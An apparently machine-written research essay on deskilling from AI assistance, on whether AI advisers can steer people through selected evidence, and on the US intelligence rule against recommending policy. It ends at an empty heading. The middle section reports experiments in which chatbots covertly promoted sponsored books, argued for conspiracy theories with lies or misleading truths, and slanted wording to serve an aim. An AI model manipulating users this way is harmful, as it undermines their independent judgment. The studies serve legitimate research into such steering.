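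Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed these 1,443 unaided procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards. The fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

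Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking or of why 37% of the patients had been referred. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

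The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures, compared with 28.4% of procedures before they had AI. That gap could be chance, but AI had raised detection by about 8 points on average in 20 randomised trials, so one would expect a clear increase. A change in the patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because using AI may have made the doctors in them worse at the unaided procedures that served as the comparison.

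Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

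| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved with AI by more than chance could plausibly explain. Their higher detection rate after the AI was removed largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, because those who had found the most polyps from the start did most of the final procedures.

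Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps. In Poland, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, which suggests that any growths they missed were mostly less dangerous. A loss of skill in Norway is still possible, since the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points.

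An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for three years after it adopted AI. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. Stronger evidence of lost skill comes from an older technology. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm stopped using it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

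### Pupils and programmers who could ask for answers

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils practised mathematics with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, or with only their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no help. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. The other had instructions, written with teachers' help, to guide pupils without solving the problem for them.

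During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guiding version scored 127% higher. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the guiding version scored about the same as the group without AI. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them. With the guiding version, they more often asked for help or tried their own answer. The guiding version also drew on teachers' knowledge of the material, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from withholding answers.

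Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group did not finish measurably faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

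Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
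| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Still, the two highest-scoring groups got complete answers from the AI. Seeing an answer doesn't seem to prevent learning if the person then works to understand it.

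Larger experiments have found the same pattern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". After 11 fraction problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning. On the next three problems, participants who had been given the chatbot got 71% right, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. In a similar test of reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

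In the fractions test, chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers later got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same on an earlier test, but they may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after it was removed. People asked for help more often when it cost less.

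Some of this may reflect less effort rather than less skill. Liu and colleagues' participants had used the AI for only about ten minutes, and they weren't paid for correct answers. In the reading test, former AI users skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the others. People who have just lost easy answers may be annoyed or see little point in continuing. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect lasted until the next day. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. The controlled experiments that can measure learning are small, and records of everyday AI use, which cover many people, don't show what those people have learned.

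In most of these comparisons, people who got guidance did about as well on their own as people who had no AI. So guidance seems to avoid the harm, but these experiments give little sign that it teaches people more than practising alone.

### AI as a tool and as a tutor

AI can improve unaided skill if teachers build it into training. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital. The students learned to judge from chest scans whether a small lung growth was cancer. After a shared lecture, they watched a 25-minute recorded lesson on ten real cases. Half the students saw a version in which the lecturer talked through an AI's outlines, measurements and estimated chance of cancer, shown on the scans. All the students then judged 30 new scans, half of them with the AI's help.

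The researchers call the AI in the lesson a "tutor" and the AI in the test a "tool", though the tutor was a set of annotated examples and couldn't answer questions. The percentages below come from their statistical model.

| AI in the lesson | AI in the test | Scans judged correctly | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 71% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 83% |

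The third row is the best evidence of learning, because these students had no AI during the test. They judged scans correctly 3 percentage points more often than students who had the ordinary lesson. That gain came from raising fewer false alarms, but they also found fewer of the cancers, and a hospital might not want that tradeoff.

Training with AI also reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance. Students who had seen AI in the lesson rejected 16% of the AI's correct recommendations in the test, while the other students rejected 23%. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations.

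The experiment by He and colleagues shows that an AI's answers can help people learn when a teacher explains them on practice cases. The pupils in Turkey also saw an AI's answers on practice problems, but nobody made them work out why the answers were right. The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't show whether using AI as a tool weakens skill, because they never retested the tool's users without it.

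### Do people notice what they have lost?

Pupils in Turkey who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or would do worse on the exam. This could make the harm last longer, because someone who feels competent has little reason to stop copying answers. A doctor who overestimates their unaided skill may also be too slow to ask a colleague for help when the AI is down.

People don't always misjudge themselves, though. The programmers who used AI rated their learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Those who had practised with AI were not measurably better or worse at predicting their scores than those who had not.

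Even people who know about the harm may not avoid it, like the chess-club players who kept asking for the best move.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Many skills have faded without much harm. Satellite navigation, for example, has made people worse at finding their way, but most arrive sooner. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, hopes that awareness of deskilling will make people think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. If an AI is always available and does a task better than any person, practising that task may be a waste of time.

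In colonoscopy, whether AI raises detection overall may depend on how often doctors use it. Suppose that lost skill caused the whole fall in the Polish adenoma detection rate, from 28.4% to 22.4%, and that AI adds the trials' average of 8.1 percentage points to the lower rate. Doctors who used AI for every patient would then find adenomas in 30.5% of them, but doctors who used it for half their patients would average about 26.5%, less than the original 28.4%. They would need to use it for about 74% of patients to match that rate. Under these assumptions, patients examined without AI would lose most, because their doctors would find adenomas in only 22.4% of them.

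Unaided skill therefore matters wherever the AI can fail or be unavailable, including in unusual cases that it handles badly. How much effort to put into keeping the skill depends on how often the AI fails and how bad the results would be. Pilots have more reason to keep it than accountants do, because a pilot must take over immediately if the autopilot fails, while an accountant can usually wait for the software to come back.

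Unaided skill also matters when someone has to check the AI's work. A programmer who never learned to find errors can approve an AI's code without being able to tell whether it is safe. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the participants who used AI were furthest behind in finding errors. The checker doesn't need every skill the AI has, and remembering a library's exact commands matters less than understanding what the code is supposed to do. But a person who can only compare the AI's answer with the AI's explanation isn't checking the answer independently.

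Independent judgment is most needed when nobody else can overrule the AI. In Germany's breast-screening programme, the second radiologist may catch the first one's lapse. A doctor working alone at night, or a judge whose ruling can't be appealed, has no such check. If that person can no longer form an independent judgment, the AI in effect makes a decision that the law assigns to a person.

Beginners have another reason to learn tasks that AI can do. Liu and colleagues argue that a pupil who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, even if no adult needs to do fractions by hand. The same may be true of junior professionals, who often learn to judge difficult cases by working through easy ones. Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over many of these early-career tasks, in accounting and law as well as programming.

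### Possible safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is regular practice without AI. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Medicine has no settled equivalent, and Mori told Lenharo in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

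The colonoscopy studies offer some clues, although they weren't designed to test this safeguard. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half their procedures without it. If their detection fell because they had lost skill, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it, possibly because doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma and so had little to learn from. The Norwegian doctors, most of whom did roughly 100 or more procedures each without AI after it was removed, performed about as well as they had before. They may have regained lost skill through practice, or never lost it.

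Unaided practice also puts real patients at risk. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, then for every 100 patients whose doctor practises without it, about eight more go home with an undetected adenoma. Practising on recorded procedures would avoid this risk and could show doctors what they had missed.

Another safeguard is to leave AI available but make people more aware of how they use it. Maier and colleagues tested this with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. Having access to this assistant did no measurable harm. People who had it scored 62% on the later test, compared with 65% for those who practised without AI.

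Some participants also got a short note after each practice problem that described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The note suggested something to notice about their own understanding on later problems, but didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned more points for a correct answer if they had asked for less help, and some got both the notes and this reward.

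The notes roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer. People who got them scored 5 or 6 percentage points higher on the later test than AI users who didn't, though the plausible range for that improvement just includes zero. Even with the notes, AI users scored only about as well as people who had practised without AI. The notes seem to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for one answer after another. After asking for one answer, people with the notes asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without them.

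The reward had no measurable effect on full-answer requests or test scores. People who could earn it used the assistant less overall, but most of their requests were still for full answers. A hospital or school that pays people to use AI less might get a similar result, with people giving up useful explanations along with the answers.

Designers can also build an AI that withholds full answers, like the guiding chatbot in Turkey. However, Maier and colleagues cite research in which this discouraged weaker learners, and other research in which people got around the restriction by using a different AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest testing cognitive forcing as a way to counter deskilling, but the health-claims trial found no lasting benefit from one form of this, making people answer first.

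*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limits on AI. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement, but not among those who had reached elite contests, where AI is banned. The paper's explanation is that people who use AI to add to their practice qualify for these contests, while those who use it as a replacement do not. Two programmers could therefore hand in the same work but have very different abilities, and an employer would discover this only by testing them without AI.

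## Can an adviser steer people through evidence alone?

An evidence-only aid is meant to leave the choice to the person, but its designers, or the AI itself, still decide which facts to gather, which to show and how to word them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that even an AI writing assistant that seems neutral must choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. If these choices can determine the person's decision, hiding the recommendation protects people less than it appears to.

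### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that an adviser can steer even someone who reasons perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants correct verdicts and convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

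With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor does better with a less informative one, which incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, that is all 30 of the guilty and 70 × 3/7 = 30 of the innocent. By Bayes' rule:

P(guilty if incriminated) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

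This is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's design | 60 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth every time | 30 | 100 |

The judge gets 70 verdicts right with or without the prosecutor's evidence, so the evidence doesn't help the judge even though all of it is genuine.

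The prosecutor can't raise the judge's average estimate of guilt. Of 100 cases, the judge thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 and impossible in 40, which averages 30%, the starting figure. But the judge convicts whenever the estimate reaches 50%, so the prosecutor brings as many cases as possible to exactly 50%. The highest possible conviction rate is the starting probability divided by the judge's threshold, here 0.3/0.5 = 60%. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict in at most 33% of cases.

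Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an adviser who can achieve a result with a set of possible findings can achieve the same result with recommendations that the other person always follows. In the example, the report has the same effect whether it reads "incriminating" or "convict", so this prosecutor would get just as many convictions if recommendations were banned.

The model's assumptions favor both the adviser and the judge. The adviser knows the judge's threshold and can order a test with exactly the right error rate, and the judge knows how the adviser chose the evidence. In practice, someone who asks an AI for the facts usually can't see which searches it skipped.

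### Selection, order and wording

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on selective evidence with 2,004 US adults. Each person saw a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had an AI summary, which drew only on those results but covered just the benefits or just the harms.

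People who saw a benefits summary rated the subject 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a harms summary rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the summaries added no information, and the results they left out were on the same page. Only the harms summaries measurably changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

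The evidence on order is mixed. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews themselves. The summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and 0.4 when they read the reviews first. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse the customers' opinions, so these results come partly from false summaries.

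Order alone had little effect on people's choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose one 26.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% when a search engine ranked them near the top, a difference that could be due to chance. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and 40.7% when it was instructed to do so covertly. Only 14.6% of people in the covert condition reported noticing any bias. Both persuading chatbots could praise books as well as describe them, so they did more than select evidence.

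An adviser can word the same facts differently to suit an aim. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models six facts about each of 160 decisions, three in favour of an option and three against. The models wrote one neutral summary and one in the role of an institution with an aim, such as enrolling a family in a health plan. The aim hardly affected which facts they included. They mentioned 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the others. But when they had an aim, they put favourable facts first more often and worded the facts to suit it. One summary described a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", though it also went beyond evidence by urging the family to enrol.

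The researchers measured the text, not readers' decisions, but they also asked two people to compare 50 pairs of summaries. For the 25 most slanted pairs, these two picked the summary written with an aim as giving too favourable an impression in 56% of their judgments, compared with 14% for the 25 least slanted.

### How far true statements can mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model was free to lie, and by 4.6 points when it was told to use only accurate arguments. About 6% of its checkable claims were still false under those instructions, but even the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by 5.1 points. The study shows that a model that openly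 takes a side can shift beliefs with mostly true statements, but it did not test an aid that appears neutral.

The drop from 11.9 to 4.6 suggests that when an AI is allowed to lie, its lies account for much of its persuasive effect. Jones and colleagues also found that persuaders who were free to lie relied on misleading truths alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations.

An AI that is not instructed to persuade may have little effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) report that voters who discussed a policy with a language model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position. They attribute the effect to conversations in which the model was instructed to argue one side. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries from three commercial browsers and found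 them less slanted than the articles. The risk of steering seems greatest when the adviser, or whoever controls it, is pursuing a particular result.

Nobody knows how long the effects of a slanted summary last, because the search and shopping experiments measured opinions straight away. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites earlier work in which persuasive conversations with AI sometimes changed attitudes for weeks.

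Writing assistants may be harder to resist, because people adopt the AI's words as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested text favouring one side shifted towards that side in a later survey. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, found the same with 2,582 people. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did, and warnings about the bias didn't prevent the shift. These assistants supplied opinions as well as facts, so the results don't isolate the effect of evidence.

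### Why a stated recommendation can be safer

If an adviser will influence the decision anyway, it may be better for it to state its preference openly. A recommendation is a definite claim that the principal can record, dispute and compare with what happened. Suppose the prosecutor had to recommend a verdict in each of the 100 cases, and the truth later came out. Half of the 60 recommendations to convict would prove wrong, whereas a record of the evidence would contain no errors, because every test result was genuine. If the judge convicted an innocent person on that evidence, the prosecutor could also say that the decision was the judge's. Costello and colleagues make the related point that fact-checkers can't flag a technically accurate claim.

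When an adviser states a preference, people can also tell which way its evidence might lean. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 points when a label identified the chatbot as an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when they also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. The instructions also revealed the order to hide the goal, which may have put people off more than the preference did.

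Disclosure had less effect in the e-book experiments. When the chatbot's sponsored titles carried a label and people knew in advance that it would promote some books, they still chose a sponsored one 55.5% of the time, which was not measurably less than the 61.2% without the warning.

Good advice also persuades people less when they suspect the adviser of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used ChatGPT to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economic policy. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the corrections 28% less effective.

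The argument for open recommendations has limits. Scoring recommendations requires many similar cases with known outcomes. An adviser can also slant the evidence behind a recommendation, and the recommendation may anchor the principal. Even a perfect record of the prosecutor's accuracy would not help the judge in the example, who already knows that half of the incriminated defendants are innocent and still convicts all 60. To do better, the judge needs some control over what the prosecutor investigates.

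### Can people audit the evidence instead?

Defenders of evidence-only advice reply that people can check evidence too, by asking the AI for the strongest case on each side, consulting several advisers, or sampling what the adviser left out.

Researchers have tested the first check mainly with AIs that weren't trying to steer anyone. Showing the evidence on every option helped people judge house prices, but a short debate between two arguments made no measurable difference to fact-checkers. On the search pages, showing both sides did not stop a one-sided summary from swaying people. Reading the sources seems to help more. In the shopping experiment, customer reviews influenced people about as much after the AI summary as before it, and when the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

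Competing advisers could in theory defeat the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose a defence lawyer can order further tests on the 60 incriminated defendants, of whom exactly half are guilty. If the lawyer orders a test that proves one of them guilty, only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, or 49%, and the judge acquits all 59. This barely improves the judge's accuracy, from 70 correct verdicts to 71. But a prosecutor who expects the lawyer to do this will do best to prove the guilt of all 30 guilty defendants, because no further test can overturn proof. The judge then gets every verdict right.

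Adding a second adviser to counter the first works only if the second wants the opposite result and can investigate just as freely. Two copies of the same AI may share a slant. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that extra advisers can leave a person worse off when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each adviser discloses less if the others are likely to disclose more.

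The nearest experimental test is the debriefing that Costello and colleagues gave people whom GPT-4o had misled. In a second conversation, the AI rebutted its earlier false claims, and belief fell by 15.4 points, to below its original level. But the participants also learned that the AI had deceived them, and if an adviser had steered people using only true statements, a second adviser would have no false claims to rebut.

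The browser study shows that sampling what was left out is practical on a large scale, but this can miss the main problem. A check for missing facts would have passed nearly all the slanted summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) similarly warns that standard measures of summary quality mostly miss framing. A better check is to have the same model summarise the same facts without the aim and compare the two versions. This detects slant, but none of these studies tested whether such audits improve decisions. The comparison also can't recover evidence that the adviser never gathered. The prosecutor leaves nothing out of the report, so an auditor would have to ask which tests the prosecutor could have ordered but didn't.

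An AI auditor may have the same weakness as the people it protects. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. When a document supporting the wrong answer was listed before one supporting the right answer, nine of the models gave measurably more wrong answers, with increases of 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the result suggests giving an auditor all the evidence instead of letting it search. Telling the models to look for contrary evidence was less dependable, because some opened more of it but became less accurate.

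## Why intelligence analysts avoid recommending policy

US intelligence analysts play a role similar to that of an evidence-only aid. They tell leaders what is happening abroad, what it means and what is likely to follow, but a rule bars them from saying what the government should do about it. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015) quotes a textbook by Mark Lowenthal, according to which policymakers may offer their own assessments, but "intelligence officers are not allowed to make policy recommendations". *Ways To Make Analysis Relevant But Not Prescriptive* (Armstrong, 2002) describes the rule as something CIA staff repeat from their first day.

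### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had worked in wartime intelligence, set out the rule against recommending policy in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, calls this probably the most influential book on US intelligence analysis. Kent wanted analysts to keep policymakers well informed and point out facts they were neglecting. He also wanted them, on request, to "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice", so even the original rule let analysts discuss policy options.

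After the war, the State Department took over Kent's research unit and scattered its analysts among regional policy offices, where they reported to the officials whose policies they were studying. Kent resigned in 1946. He thought good management could fix some of the problems with this arrangement, such as officials wasting analysts' time on trivial questions, but he saw no way to stop analysts from bending their conclusions to suit their bosses. He proposed putting analysts in a separate organisation and having them work hard to find out what policymakers needed, because he admitted that it was more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policy than too close to it.

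Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American research at what became the CIA, attacked the book in a review the same year. He complained that intelligence officers treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read out. He wanted them to help leaders change events. For example, he thought an analyst should explain what would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power and how outsiders could influence the outcome, rather than predict that he would take power in six months. Kendall also objected that analysts never considered alternatives to current US policy, because they regarded these as a domestic matter.

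Kendall had a point, because if a government's next move depends on whether the United States threatens it, nobody can forecast the move without assuming something about US policy. But analysts can make a forecast for each possible policy without saying which policy is best, so they could do much of what Kendall wanted without breaking Kent's rule. Davis, who spent years at the CIA, also thinks the two doctrines are compatible.

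In practice, the CIA moved back and forth between them. Analysts had a regular place in President Eisenhower's planning meetings in the 1950s, but less of one under Kennedy. Nixon and Henry Kissinger were openly hostile to them. Kent became more protective of analysts' independence, and warned a colleague that analysts who spent time with policy officials would become advocates and "serve power rather than truth".

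Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, pushed for every assessment to explain what it meant for US policy and, preferably, to identify an opportunity or a threat. The experienced analysts Davis taught at the time regularly cited Kent as a reason to resist.

Gates later faced accusations of politicisation, which means letting policy preferences shape intelligence. The accusations came up again when he was nominated to lead the CIA in 1991. In *Guarding Against Politicization*, a speech to CIA staff, Gates (1992) said that even the perception of a tainted search for truth was deeply troubling. Tomes reports that Gates asked managers to encourage dissent and analysts to challenge their managers. These remedies are aimed at distorted analysis and don't require analysts to keep away from policymakers.

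### What the current directive forbids

Analysts across the US intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Its current text, *Analytic Standards* (2015), bars analysts from shaping assessments for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint" and from letting "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence their judgments.

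The directive doesn't expressly forbid recommending a policy. An analyst who assessed the evidence fairly and then added a recommendation might comply with its wording but break the professional norm. ODNI's *2009 National Intelligence A Consumer's Guide* (2009) gives examples of what intelligence cannot do, such as predict the future with certainty, but doesn't mention recommending policy among them. The norm seems to depend more on training and custom than on a written ban.

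Analysts also have to do much more than list evidence. Under the directive, they must open with a clear main message, weigh other explanations, and say how likely their conclusions are ("likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%). They shouldn't avoid a difficult judgment just because it might be wrong. They should explain what their findings imply and what affects "opportunities for action".

An analyst can write that a blockade will probably fail, but not that the president should reject it. For a president who wants a blockade only if it is likely to work, the forecast is still enough to decide against it.

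### Four reasons for the rule

The usual reason for avoiding recommendations is objectivity, which covers two worries. Kent's main worry in 1949 was that analysts would tell their bosses what those bosses wanted to hear, and his solution was to give the analysts different bosses. Avoiding recommendations addresses the other worry, that people who propose a policy have a stake in its success. Suppose an analyst urges sanctions in the spring, and the president asks in the autumn whether they are working. Saying "no" would mean admitting a mistake, so the analyst may be slow to see that the sanctions have failed.

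However, an analyst who privately favours sanctions can still slant the evidence towards them. *How Do I Deal With Politicization?* by Pherson and Pherson cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who calls this bottom-up politicisation, as opposed to pressure from officials above. The slant may even be harder to spot when the analyst doesn't state a preference, as with an AI that steers people through its choice of facts.

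Analysts also avoid recommending policy to maintain trust. Davis argues that independent analysts give officials competing to influence the president a level playing field, and that their independence also helps them earn Congress's trust. One of the Phersons, who served as the senior analyst for Latin America, used to send each paper to every department involved in an issue, whichever one had asked for it. The Phersons advise analysts who are reluctant to share a paper this widely to rewrite it. An agency known for backing a policy would struggle to maintain such trust, especially under a new president who had campaigned against that policy.

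A separate argument, based on democratic accountability, is that the president should make the choices because voters can remove a president but not an analyst. In the 1940s, critics feared that a central intelligence agency would become powerful enough to threaten democracy, and Davis notes that its supporters had a reason to play down its influence on policy. But accountability doesn't strictly require analysts to withhold recommendations, because a president who hears one can reject it and still has to answer for the decision. Kendall drew the opposite conclusion, that intelligence should serve politicians more directly because they answer to voters.

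Finally, the leader knows more about the government's aims. Kent thought that analysts should supply knowledge of the outside world and that people who understood US politics should use it to make policy. Pherson and Pherson add that leaders have other sources of information and must decide how much risk to take. Even with a perfect forecast of what a military strike would achieve, a president would still have to decide whether the result would be worth the deaths.

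The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, similarly promises to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can say how far emissions must fall to keep warming below a given level, but governments choose the level. Trust and differing aims are probably the main reasons here, because the panel serves nearly 200 governments that want different things. It works more closely with them in one way than Kent would have liked, since their representatives approve the summaries of its reports line by line.

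### How analysts discuss options

Strictly separating analysts from policymakers can make analysis useless. Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* reviews several official and independent reports from the 1990s, most of which recommended bringing analysts closer to policymakers. In 1996, a commission set up by Congress concluded that irrelevance was a greater danger than politicisation.

One solution is "opportunity analysis", which identifies ways to advance US interests, weaknesses in foreign leaders and movements, factors the United States can influence, and the likely results of particular US actions. Doug MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis in the mid-1990s, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to study the opponent so that the coach can plan how to win, not to predict the score.

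Policymakers often asked the Phersons' Latin America analyst, "What do you think I should do?" He learned that the best reply was to set out three or four options, explain the advantages and disadvantages of each and how confident the agencies were in the intelligence behind them, and leave the choice to the policymaker. Analysts overstep their role if they say which option the policymaker should adopt.

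How much this leaves to the leader depends on the options. Suppose a hostile state closes a shipping lane, and analysts give these invented estimates:

| Option | Chance that the lane reopens | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Send naval escorts | 70% | 20% |
| Negotiate | 50% | 5% |

Escorts raise the chance of reopening the lane by 20 percentage points and the chance of war by 15. If these are the only things that matter, escorts are better only if

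0.20 × benefit of reopening > 0.15 × harm of war

That is, the harm of war must be less than about 1.33 times the benefit of reopening the lane. A leader who thinks war would be far worse than that should negotiate. The analysts leave the leader a choice because their figures don't measure how bad a war would be. But if negotiation had an 80% chance of reopening the lane, it would be better both for reopening the lane and for avoiding war, and the table would amount to a recommendation.

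The rule also allows analysts to change roles. By tradition, they can spend a year or two in a policy office, doing that office's normal work. Davis suggests shorter stints, even of a single day, as long as nobody presents the analyst's policy work as an intelligence assessment. A proposal from fp21 (2023) would go further by placing analysts inside policy offices at every level.

Democratic government doesn't require as much distance between analysts and policymakers as the United States keeps. Pherson and Pherson say that British and Canadian analysts often work closely with policymakers and support their decisions directly. They attribute the greater distance in the United States partly to its much larger bureaucracies and partly to Kent's influence.

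### Pressure and error under the rule

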